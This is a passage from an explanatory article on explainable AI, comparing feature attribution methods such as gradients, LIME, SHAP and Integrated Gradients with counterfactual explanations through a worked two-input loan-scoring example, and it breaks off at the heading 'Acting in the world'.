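# Explaining AI decisions by their input features, and how much explanation a decision needs

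## What it means to trace a decision to its inputs

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways to help people understand what AI systems produce and why. Much of this research concerns decisions about individuals, such as a bank's software scoring a loan application or a hospital's software estimating a patient's risk of dying. One common way to explain such a result is to identify which inputs produced it and assign a number to each one's share. Researchers call this feature attribution.

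### The parts of a decision

A *model* here is a mathematical function that takes facts about a case and returns a result. Each fact is a *feature*, or input variable, such as an income, a pixel or a word. The result, called the *output*, is often a score or a probability, which an organisation turns into a decision by setting a cut-off.

Features can be unlike anything a loan officer would ask about. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) studies a German online furniture shop that ships goods before collecting payment. Besides a credit bureau's score, the shop uses data that customers leave by visiting its website, including device type, time of day and whether they type everything in lower case. It screens out customers whose predicted default rate exceeds 10 percent.

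A *global* explanation describes how a model behaves across all cases, while a *local* one accounts for a single output, such as one applicant's score. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) divide explanation techniques into two groups. The first is to use an *interpretable model*, such as a short decision tree, that is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The second is to use a model too complex for anyone to follow, such as a large neural network, and compute a *post-hoc explanation* of it afterwards. Most post-hoc techniques only approximate the model, so their explanations can be wrong about what it computes.

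Feature attribution is usually local and post-hoc. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) phrases the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" and defines the answer as a list with one number per feature. In most methods, those numbers divide up the difference between the output for the case being explained and the output for a *baseline*, which may be a single reference case or an average over many.

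### A loan model small enough to check

Two inputs are enough to show the difficulty. An invented bank scores its applicants by this formula:

$$\text{score} = 20 + 30a + 10b + 20ab$$

Here *a* is 1 if the applicant's income is high and 0 if it is low, and *b* is 1 if the applicant's debt is low and 0 if it is high. The bank approves any score of 50 or more.

| Income | Debt | Score | Bank's decision |
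|---|---|---|---|
| low (a = 0) | high (b = 0) | 20 | refuse |
| low (a = 0) | low (b = 1) | 30 | refuse |
| high (a = 1) | high (b = 0) | 50 | approve |
| high (a = 1) | low (b = 1) | 80 | approve |

The applicant has a low income and high debt. She scores 20 and the bank refuses her.

Anyone can read this model, and the table is a complete global explanation of it. The model is a useful test case because readers can check any account of the refusal against the table's four rows.

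Suppose first that the formula stopped after 10b. It would then be clear how much each input mattered. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that for models that only add up weighted inputs, the standard definition of a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline. Compared with someone with a high income and low debt, the applicant would lose 30 points for income and 10 for debt. Some questions in physics can be answered just as clearly. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. We can calculate which contributed more because classical physics has separate laws for the force from each.

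The term 20ab adds 20 points only when income is high *and* debt is low, so those points can't be credited to either input alone. Such a term is called an *interaction*. It is part of the formula and doesn't depend on whether the inputs are correlated, for example whether high earners tend to have low debts.

The applicant scores 60 points lower than the person who scores 80. If we start from the 80 and lower the income first, the score falls to 30, so income accounts for 50 points of the gap and debt for the remaining 10. If we raise the debt first, the score falls to 50, so debt and income account for 30 points each. Income's share of the gap therefore depends on the order of the changes, which exists only in the calculation. The Shapley value, a method of fair division from game theory, averages each feature's contribution over all such orders.

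Knowing the full formula did not help with any of this. The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised the same problem in 1974 about attempts to say how much of a person's height comes from genes and how much from environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (2006) observed that if two men lay bricks, one can count the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. He concluded that when causes interact, nobody can assign amounts to the causes of an individual event.

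Scientists had got around this, in Lewontin's account, by changing the subject. They stopped asking what produced a person's height and asked what produced its *deviation from the average*. He objected that the answer then depends on the population that supplies the average. Baselines import the same dependence into feature attribution:

- Against the person who scores 80, the applicant's shortfall is 60 points, which income and debt share in some disputed way.
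- Against someone with a high income and high debt, it is 30 points, all of them due to income.
- Against someone with a low income and low debt, it is 10 points, all due to debt.

In a town where everybody has a low income, income would explain none of the differences between applicants, even though it has the larger weight in the formula. All of these statements are true. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who reports an attribution should also report its assumptions.

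### Three questions behind one "because"

"The bank refused her because of her income" can answer at least three different questions, and much of the dispute over explanations comes from confusing them.

Tracing a decision to its inputs can mean describing what the model computed. The applicant's score stayed at 20 because none of the formula's three additions applied. Attribution reduces this kind of fact to one number per feature.

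A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. A high income alone would have raised the score to 50, and the bank would have approved. Low debt alone would have raised it only to 30, and the bank would still have refused. A counterfactual explanation can therefore name income by itself but never debt by itself, yet both of the splits against the 80-point baseline attribute at least 10 points to debt. Inputs can also receive equal attributions when changing them has unequal effects. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses a function of three independent inputs, X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each input equals 1 and has an average of 0. The three inputs have equal Shapley values, but a change to X₂ or X₃ moves the output twice as far as the same change to X₁. For this reason, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) treats inferring how the model would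 respond to a changed input as a separate task and ties it to *recourse*, meaning what a person can do in the world to obtain a different decision. Even a correct counterfactual may offer no recourse, since the applicant cannot simply decide to earn more.

The formula doesn't show what is true in the world, such as whether low incomes make people default or whether this applicant would have repaid.

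A *model cause* is an input that alters the model's output when changed, while a *world cause* is a fact that alters other facts outside the computer when changed. The standard example comes from a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that one of the models, a set of readable rules, learned that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

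Asthma was thus a model cause of a low risk score, since changing that input from "no" to "yes" lowered the score. In reality, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the intensive care saved people. An attribution that gave asthma a negative number would have described the model correctly, but a hospital that took it for medical knowledge would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had produced the pattern. The project's researchers caught the rule because they could read it. They then decided not to use neural networks, their most accurate models, on patients because those might contain similar patterns that nobody could see.

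Credit scoring has the same gap. In the furniture shop's data, Berg and colleagues found that the difference in default rates between Apple and Android users was as large as the difference between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile. They interpreted the device as a proxy for income. If a model uses that feature, a customer who borrows a friend's iPhone gets a better score without being any better able to pay.

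Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right kind of attribution depends on what the person asking wants to know. Someone refused a loan needs attributions that are true to the model, crediting only the features it uses. A biologist looking for genes behind a drug response cares little about any one model, and is better served by attributions that are true to the data, spreading credit over correlated genes. The distinction is sensible, but an attribution can be true to the data and still be wrong about the world. The pneumonia records showed fewer deaths among asthmatics, so attributions true to those records would have repeated the mistaken rule that asthma lowers risk. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's members questioned the rule themselves and then asked doctors,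 who thought that faster and more aggressive care for asthmatics probably explained the pattern.

### Who asks, and what for

Liao and Varshney list the groups who commonly want explanations and what they use them for. Four of them matter for the loan:

- The applicant wants to contest the refusal or to find out how to get a different answer next time. She may also want to know whether the system discriminates against people like her.
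- The loan officer, who works with the score, has to judge whether to rely on it in this case, and has to face the applicant afterwards.
- The developer wants to find mistakes in the model and repair them.
- The auditor or regulator checks whether the bank complies with the law and with standards of fairness, safety and privacy.

A developer chasing a fault needs to know what the model computed. The applicant mostly needs to know what would have changed the outcome. An auditor may need both, with documentation, for thousands of applicants. These needs can conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formality and accountability regulators ask for may be at odds with the simplicity end users want. Official definitions of explainability differ in a similar way. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) quotes US regulatory agencies, which define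 it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The paper contrasts this with the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which centre on whether the people affected can understand how an outcome came about.

Explanations mainly served developers, at least in the field's earlier years. The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that engineers and data scientists were the main users of local explanations, which helped them check models before release. Few explanations reached the people affected by the decisions.

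Not all of users' questions are about features. Liao, Varshney and their collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 AI applications and collected more than 50 questions that users ask. Some were "why" and "why not" questions. Others, which an attribution does not answer, were about how well the system performs, what data its makers trained it on and what users can do with its output.

### Stakes and sensitive data

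How much explanation a decision needs depends partly on its *impact*, meaning how much it can help or harm the person it concerns. The furniture shop's customers can pay up front if they are refused payment by invoice, so they lose some convenience. A pneumonia patient whom a hospital wrongly sends home may die. The harm from a loan refusal can fall almost anywhere between these, depending on what the money was for. Financial supervisors already take impact into account. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors that insurers should explain the outcomes of their AI systems, especially where those systems have a material impact on consumers or on the insurer's solvency.

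*Data sensitivity* also matters. It is how much harm or offence the use or mention of a piece of data can cause. Use and mention are easy to confuse.

Some data are sensitive because the law protects them. Berg and colleagues note that the German credit bureau in their study may use information, such as gender, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars US bureaus from using. European law treats health and ethnicity, among others, as special categories. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can depend on a protected feature through correlated features, even when the protected feature is left out. A truthful list of the inputs would then omit the feature that the applicant most wants to know about.

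Other facts are sensitive because hearing them hurts, or because the wrong person might hear them. An applicant's husband might open a refusal letter that mentions gambling debts, or a risk score might reveal to a patient how ill she is. The two kinds overlap only partly. Sex is protected in lending, though most people would not mind seeing theirs on a form, while gambling debts may have no special legal status even when someone very much wants them kept out of print. So high stakes are a reason to tell people more, but sensitive data are sometimes a reason to be careful about what to tell and to whom.

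### Four positions

Researchers and regulators have drawn different lessons from these difficulties, and their views fall roughly into four positions.

1. Feature attribution, with its baseline and method stated openly, is the most widely usable account of a single decision.
2. An explanation should state causes and counterfactuals, because people need to know what would have changed the result.
3. For decisions that matter, organisations should use models that people can read, or test thoroughly how a system behaves, instead of relying on explanations after the fact.
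4. No single form of explanation suits every case, so its depth and content should follow the stakes, the data and the person asking.

These positions differ on four questions: whether attributions correctly describe what a model computes, whether the approach also works for language models, whether explanations help the people who receive them, and what the law requires.

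## The case for feature attribution

The loan formula explains itself because four rows cover every possible applicant. With 14 yes-or-no inputs the table would need 16,384 rows, and most real inputs, such as a salary, take many more than two values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that a complex one needs an *explanation model*, meaning a simpler stand-in that approximates it. Their stand-in is a sum:

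$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \phi_2 z_2 + \dots + \phi_n z_n$$

Each $z_i$ is 1 if feature *i* keeps the value it has in the case being explained, and 0 if we treat that value as missing. The number $\phi_0$ is the output with every value missing, and $\phi_i$ is feature *i*'s attribution. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods all produce sums of this form, even though their procedures look different.

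A sum of feature contributions has no term for interactions between features, so it usually loses some information. Supporters of feature attribution accept this loss in exchange for the method's benefits.

Feature attribution can explain any model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that explanation techniques should treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, because people can't understand many of the best models and nobody knows what future ones will look like. A bank can then replace its model and keep the form of its explanations. It can also compare how two competing models arrive at their scores before choosing one.

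The list is also specific to the applicant's own case. A feature that matters a lot across all cases may not matter in hers, and vice versa. For example, a bank might truthfully say that payment history counts most in its model, but that would not explain why it refused an applicant whose payment history is spotless.

With some methods, the numbers assigned to the features add up to the result. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, think this matters most where an organisation uses the model's score as a number, for example to set insurance premiums from credit data. A customer who pays 200 more than the reference customer can then see how much of the 200 came from each feature.

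Lenders in the United States already give refused applicants a few specific reasons, such as insufficient income or too much existing debt. A bank can produce a similar list by sorting the attributions and keeping the largest negative ones. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. A short list shows that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can use this list and their knowledge of flu to judge whether to trust the prediction.

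All of this depends on where the numbers come from.

### Gradients

The cheapest way to get them is to measure how steeply the output rises with each feature at the case in question:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here *f* is the model and *x* is the case. The list of slopes for all the features is the *gradient*. Neural-network software already computes gradients during training, so this kind of explanation takes about one forward and one backward pass through the network. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used gradients to make saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that bear on a particular label. The maps located objects well enough to be the starting point for separating them from the background, with no separate training for that task.

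To take slopes of the loan formula, we treat income and debt as if they could have any value between 0 and 1. At the applicant's position (*a* = 0, *b* = 0), the score rises by 30 per unit of *a* and by 10 per unit of *b*. She is one unit below the 80-point person on each, so multiplying slope by distance gives −30 for income and −10 for debt. These sum to −40, but her score is 60 points lower than that person's. The slopes at her position leave out the 20 points for having both advantages, because raising only one feature adds none of those points.

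A common variant multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Both of the applicant's values are 0, so both attributions would be 0. The variant implicitly uses a file of all zeros as its baseline, and the bank happened to code low income and high debt as 0.

Slopes can fail even with a single input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives *x* no credit, even though *x* is the only input and the whole reason the output is 1 and not 0. If a bank's score stopped rising above a certain salary, gradients would give income no credit for any applicant earning more than that.

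### LIME

A slope covers only the immediate surroundings of a case. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016, makes larger changes and needs no slopes. It works as follows:

1. Describe the case in parts that people understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, and mark each part as present.
2. Make many altered copies in which a random selection of the parts is missing. For a text this means deleting words, and for an image it means greying out patches.
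3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a small linear model to the weighted copies, using no more than a fixed number of parts. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The weight of a copy *z* is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *D* measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The fitting step makes the weighted sum of squared errors, $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, as small as possible, where *z'* records which parts the copy keeps.

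The loan case has only four possible copies, so we can use all of them. Suppose a missing fact takes its value from the person who scores 80, and a copy's weight is divided by three for each fact that differs from the applicant's. The best-fitting linear model then gives −35 for income and −15 for debt, and predicts a score of 18.75 for the applicant, who scored 20. Dividing the weight by nine instead gives −32 and −12, and equal weights give −40 and −20. We can't tell from the applicant's file which weighting is right, and Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb.

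LIME can still catch serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. A model that relies on such coincidences would do badly on messages from other sources, a problem that the test accuracy did not reveal.

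Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where the method fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, there may be no linear model that fits it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users the fitting error, which gives some warning of this.

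### Shapley values and SHAP

Income's share of the 60-point gap depended on the order of the changes, which is why the Shapley value averages over all orders. For a feature *i* in a set *F* of *n* features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *v(S)* is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have their baseline values. The term in brackets is the change in output from adding feature *i* to *S*. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

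Against the 80-point baseline, the calculation has two orders:

| Order | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income changes first | 30 − 80 = −50 | 20 − 30 = −10 | −60 |
| Debt changes first | 20 − 50 = −30 | 50 − 80 = −30 | −60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −40 | −20 | −60 |

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), Lundberg and Lee's version, usually compares the case with an average over many people rather than with one person. Suppose the bank's four kinds of applicant are equally common. The average score is 45 overall, 25 among people with a low income, and 35 among people with high debt. The same calculation now gives −17.5 for income and −7.5 for debt, which together account for the 25 points between the average score and the applicant's 20. Income and debt are unrelated in this population. When features are correlated, we have to choose whether to fill in missing values from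 everybody or only from people who resemble the applicant. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, and *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the first.

Exact calculation soon requires too much computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with each new feature. Thirty features have more than a billion combinations. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Three kinds of shortcut exist for models with more features.

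One method is to draw orders at random and average over them. The estimate is right on average and becomes more precise with more orders.

Another, Kernel SHAP, repairs LIME. Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values and found that there is an answer. For a copy that keeps *k* of the *n* features, the weight is

$$\pi = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

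This weight is largest for copies that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing, whereas LIME's falls steadily with distance. It is infinite for the original case and the baseline, so the fitted sum has to match both exactly. In the loan case, the other two copies alone would give −50 for income and −30 for debt, which overshoots the required −60 by 20. The regression splits the excess equally, giving −40 and −20. For large models, software runs the regression on a sample of copies, so the result is again an estimate.

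TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact SHAP values for models made of many trees. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the trees' depth. Tree-based models are common for tabular data, including credit data, which is a large part of SHAP's practical appeal.

### Four properties and what they settle

Averaging over orders is a reasonable thing to do, but so are other ways of dividing 60 points. The argument for Shapley values in particular starts from properties that any fair division ought to have:

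- *Completeness*: the attributions sum to the difference between the output for the case and the output for the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Symmetry*: two features with interchangeable roles get equal attributions.
- *Zero credit for unused features*: a feature that never affects the output gets 0.

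The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule has all four, and the loan case is small enough to show why. For the person who scores 80, switching to low income alone lowers the score by 50 points, and switching to high debt alone lowers it by 30. Switching both lowers it by only 60, because the 20 points for having both advantages can be lost only once. The total change therefore has three parts: −50 for low income, −30 for high debt, and a correction of +20 that applies only when both are present.

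Debt plays no part in the −50, so income must get all of it. Likewise, debt must get all of the −30. The two features are interchangeable in the +20, so each gets 10. Linearity lets us add up the pieces, which gives −40 for income and −20 for debt. The four properties therefore allow only one attribution, and the same argument works for any number of features.

Lundberg and Lee reach the same values from a different starting point. Alongside completeness, they require *consistency*, which means that if a bank changes its model so that income contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, the attribution for income must not fall. Otherwise, the bank could make income matter more and then tell applicants that it matters less. They prove that, once we fix what a missing value means, only Shapley values meet this requirement together with completeness and a technical condition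 about missing features. LIME with its usual weights does not meet all three.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue from the properties an attribution method should have because they could not find a reliable test of which method gives the right numbers. One obvious candidate is to scramble the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how far the score falls, but the score might fall merely because the network has never seen such a mangled picture. Every experiment they could think of mixed up faults in the explanation with faults in the model or in the altered data. Their axioms exclude faults in the method itself but do not address the other two kinds.

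I find the argument strong as far as bookkeeping goes.

This approach yields a rule that anyone can check and that treats all features alike, and economists use closely related rules to divide the cost of shared projects among participants. But the equal split of the 20 points comes from the symmetry requirement, not from measurement, so Lewontin's objection about the mortar and the bricks still applies. A supporter has to answer that people who need an account of a decision can accept a convention if it is the same for everybody.

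### Integrated Gradients

Shapley values change one feature at a time. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, changes all of them together. It moves in a straight line from the baseline *x′* to the case *x* and averages each feature's slope along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

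The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. Each small step along the line changes the output slightly, and the slopes show how much of that change comes from each feature. Adding up all the steps gives the whole difference between the two outputs, so completeness holds. Flat stretches do less harm because the line also crosses the parts where the output was still rising.

In the loan case, income and debt both move from 1 to 0. The slope for income falls from 50 to 30 and averages 40. The slope for debt falls from 30 to 10 and averages 20. Multiplying each average by the feature's change of −1 gives attributions of −40 for income and −20 for debt, the same as the Shapley values.

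Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. With 20 steps, the loan case gives −39.5 and −19.5, which add up to −59 instead of −60. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum to within 5 percent, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. Needing so few steps makes the method practical for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so computing Shapley values would take 10,000 runs of the network for even one order of changes.

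Against the 80-point baseline, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times distance | −30 | −10 | −40 |
| LIME, weight falling to a third per change | −35 | −15 | −50 |
| Shapley values | −40 | −20 | −60 |
| Integrated Gradients | −40 | −20 | −60 |

The last two rows agree because the formula's only interaction is a simple product. With other formulas, the two methods can give different results. For example, a bank might lend the smaller of two amounts, one that the applicant's income supports and one that her collateral supports. If her income supports 1 unit and her collateral supports 3, the bank lends 1. The baseline is a person with 0 for both. Income is always the smaller amount along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant, so Integrated Gradients gives income all the credit. The Shapley calculation gives each feature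 half, because the loan stays at 0 until the second feature changes, and each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function, without the bank, and call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other.

Both methods have all four properties in some form, so the properties alone don't settle which is better. The 2017 paper claimed that Integrated Gradients was unique within a certain class of methods, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new proofs of uniqueness from four different sets of properties. One set keeps completeness, linearity and zero credit for unused features, but replaces symmetry with a stronger condition.

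Sundararajan and colleagues also require *implementation invariance*, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions, even if they differ internally. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because it uses slopes, which depend only on the function the network computes. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, fail it because they pass the output back through the network layer by layer, so two networks that treat every applicant identically can produce different explanations.

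As with LIME, some of the best evidence for the method comes from faults that it exposed. In a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a biological target, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers found that the network's design failed to combine information about atoms with information about their bonds. In a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, the attributions showed that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the attributions concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. That is encouraging, but it shows only that the highlighted areas looked right to people.

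### Compared with what?

So far the applicant has mostly faced the best possible customer. A different comparison changes the answer more than a different method does. Here are her Shapley values against several baselines:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 80 | −40 | −20 |
| High income, high debt | 50 | −30 | 0 |
| Low income, low debt | 30 | 0 | −10 |
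| Average of the four kinds of applicant | 45 | −17.5 | −7.5 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers as the table in every row. Which row is useful depends on the question. The first row helps an applicant see why she isn't among the bank's best customers. The second helps her see what separates her from a person who only just got a loan, because 50 is the lowest score that the bank approves. A refusal letter based on one of these rows would list debt as a reason, while a letter based on the other would leave it out.

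For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, such as an all-black picture. But black pixels can be part of what a picture shows, and Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead. They cite experiments in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign of most attributions. A loan file has no obvious equivalent of a black picture because no income is neutral, so the bank has to decide whom to compare the applicant with.

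Critics treat this dependence as a defect, but Sarpong and Commey reply that it is one only if researchers don't name their baseline or if they present the result as the one true attribution. That seems right for a technical report, but it puts a burden on the bank to tell the applicant what the comparison was. Otherwise she will take "your debt counted against you" as a plain fact about her application.

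Attributions also depend on which output they explain. The ones above divide up the score, but the applicant cares about the decision. We can count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and compare her again with the person who scores 80. Lowering income turns approval into refusal whether it is changed before or after debt, while raising debt never changes the decision. Income's Shapley value is now −1 and debt's is 0, even though debt accounted for 20 of the 60 missing points.

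### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy traces the differences between methods to five choices that users rarely see. Each method involves at least one of these choices, but none involves all five.

| Choice | Question it answers | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Whether one person or an average over many supplies the missing fact |
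| Reference | Compared with what? | The person who scores 80, the person who scores 50, or the average |
| Path | By what route does the baseline turn into the case? | Income and debt sliding together along a straight line |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count as close? | How fast LIME's weights fall |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network's layers? | Does not arise, since the formula has no layers |

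When two attribution methods disagree about a case, Sarpong and Commey would first check whether both were set up the same way. If one compares the applicant with the average customer and the other with the best customer, we learn nothing about the model from their disagreement. This check answers part of the complaint that attribution methods contradict each other, but it doesn't help a bank decide which comparison to use.

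Their checklist for anyone who publishes an attribution has ten items. Three of them pin down the question:

- the model and the exact output, such as a score, a probability or a decision
- what counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling before display
- the baseline

Four describe the calculation:

- how the method fills in absent features
- the path, or the way in which the method samples combinations
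- which properties hold and which don't
- the number of samples or steps, with an estimate of the error

The remaining three concern evidence:

- whether the attributions change when someone replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, as they should
- at least one measure of faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation matches what the model computes, and one of stability
- the known weaknesses that could affect this particular use

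Sarpong and Commey fill in such a report for an illustrative credit model to show how short it can be. The model consists of many decision trees and uses 14 columns of data to estimate the probability that a borrower will default. TreeSHAP computes the attributions exactly, with 1,000 training records as the baseline. They disclose in the report that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect, and warn that the attributions understate the joint effect of the two.

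This setup follows their advice to use TreeSHAP by default for data in tables and to fill in missing values from the whole reference population. For medicine, they describe a more cautious practice of running several methods side by side, documenting how each behaves when the model's weights are random, and having medical experts evaluate the explanations in the setting where doctors will use them.

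The checklist is a proposal for researchers and reviewers, and no professional body has adopted it as a standard. Most of it would mean little to a refused applicant, except for the baseline, which a bank could state in one sentence: compared with applicants who were only just approved, her income lowered her score by 30 points and her debt made no difference.

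## The case for causal and counterfactual explanations

Suppose the bank compares the applicant with its best customers and tells her that low income lowered her score by 40 points and high debt lowered it by 20. She can't easily earn more, so she pays off her debt and reapplies. Her score rises from 20 to 30, and the bank refuses her again. The attribution was correct, but paying off the debt could recover only 10 of those 20 points. The other 10 were debt's half of a 20-point bonus that the formula adds only when income is high and debt is low.

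People who favour causal and counterfactual explanations think an explanation has to state what would have changed the result, and that the bank's did not. For her, a high income would have changed it, with or without low debt.

### The closest case with a different result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) turned this idea into a procedure in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. Wachter and her colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out how to get a different one next time. They argue that people can do all of this without understanding how the model works.

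The idea comes from the philosophy of knowledge. On one account, a person knows something only if they would not believe it were it false. By analogy, a fact explains a decision if the model would have decided differently without it. Many changes to a file might do that, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest one:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

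Here *x* is the applicant's file, *x′* is an altered file, *y′* is the output she wanted, and *d* measures how far apart the two files are. The number λ sets how much missing the target matters compared with changing the file. Software finds the best *x′* for a small λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target.

The loan case has only four files to try. We can count each changed fact as a distance of 1 and set the target at 50, the lowest score the bank approves.

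| Income | Debt | Score | Distance | Total when λ = 0.001 | Total when λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | 20 | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |
| low | low | 30 | 1 | 1.4 | 5 |
| high | high | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| high | low | 80 | 2 | 2.9 | 11 |

At the smaller λ, the formula has its lowest value when nothing changes. At the larger λ, it has its lowest value when only income changes, which is the right answer. The formula penalises overshooting as heavily as falling short, so a score of 80 counts as a miss of 30 points. Later versions drop the target score and require only that the decision change.

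This approach needs no baseline, but it does need a measure of distance, and the choice of measure affects the result. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. They looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. For one student with an exam score of 30.5 and a grade average of 3.3, straight-line distance produced an exam score of 31.2 and a grade average of 4.4, which is above the usual American maximum of 4. Grade averages vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large change in them added little to the distance. When the researchers divided each difference by the feature's standard deviation, the exam score rose to 33.0 and the grade average stayed at 3.3.

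The choice of distance is therefore a convention, much like the choice of baseline, which changes the numbers the applicant receives. The choice of distance has milder consequences because it only changes which of several true statements she hears first. Anyone with access to the model can check such a statement by running the model once on the altered file.

A bank can also give a counterfactual without revealing its formula, and the applicant doesn't need to understand the formula. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly to avoid the legal dispute over whether Europeans have a right to have algorithms explained. The EU's highest court has since suggested something similar in a remark about varying a person's data.

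### Many answers for one refusal

A refusal can have several counterfactuals. If the bank's cut-off were 30 instead of 50, either a high income or low debt would have been enough. If it were 60, she would have needed both. In a real file with dozens of columns, many combinations of changes might reverse the refusal, and a bank that reports only one has chosen it for her, perhaps in its own interest.

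Wachter and colleagues accept that a single counterfactual can be unhelpful. It might name a correct fact that the person can't change, even though a different change within their power would have worked. They recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, which software can find by starting the search from different random points. To keep each one short, they measure distance by adding up the absolute differences between features, which favours changing a few features a lot over changing many slightly. In a model of diabetes risk with ten inputs, one of the resulting counterfactuals was that a woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test had been 154.3.

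The diabetes example also shows that such a statement may not work as advice, since nobody can simply choose to have an insulin level of 154.3. But the woman could check whether the laboratory had recorded her level correctly, which is one use Wachter and colleagues have in mind. Their method treats features as independent of one another. This makes sense for finding errors in a file, because mistyping someone's income doesn't change their recorded debt.

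Changing one fact about a person's life can change others, even though each column in a data file can be edited separately. If the applicant finds a better job, for example, she may well use the extra income to pay off her debt.

### Acting in the world

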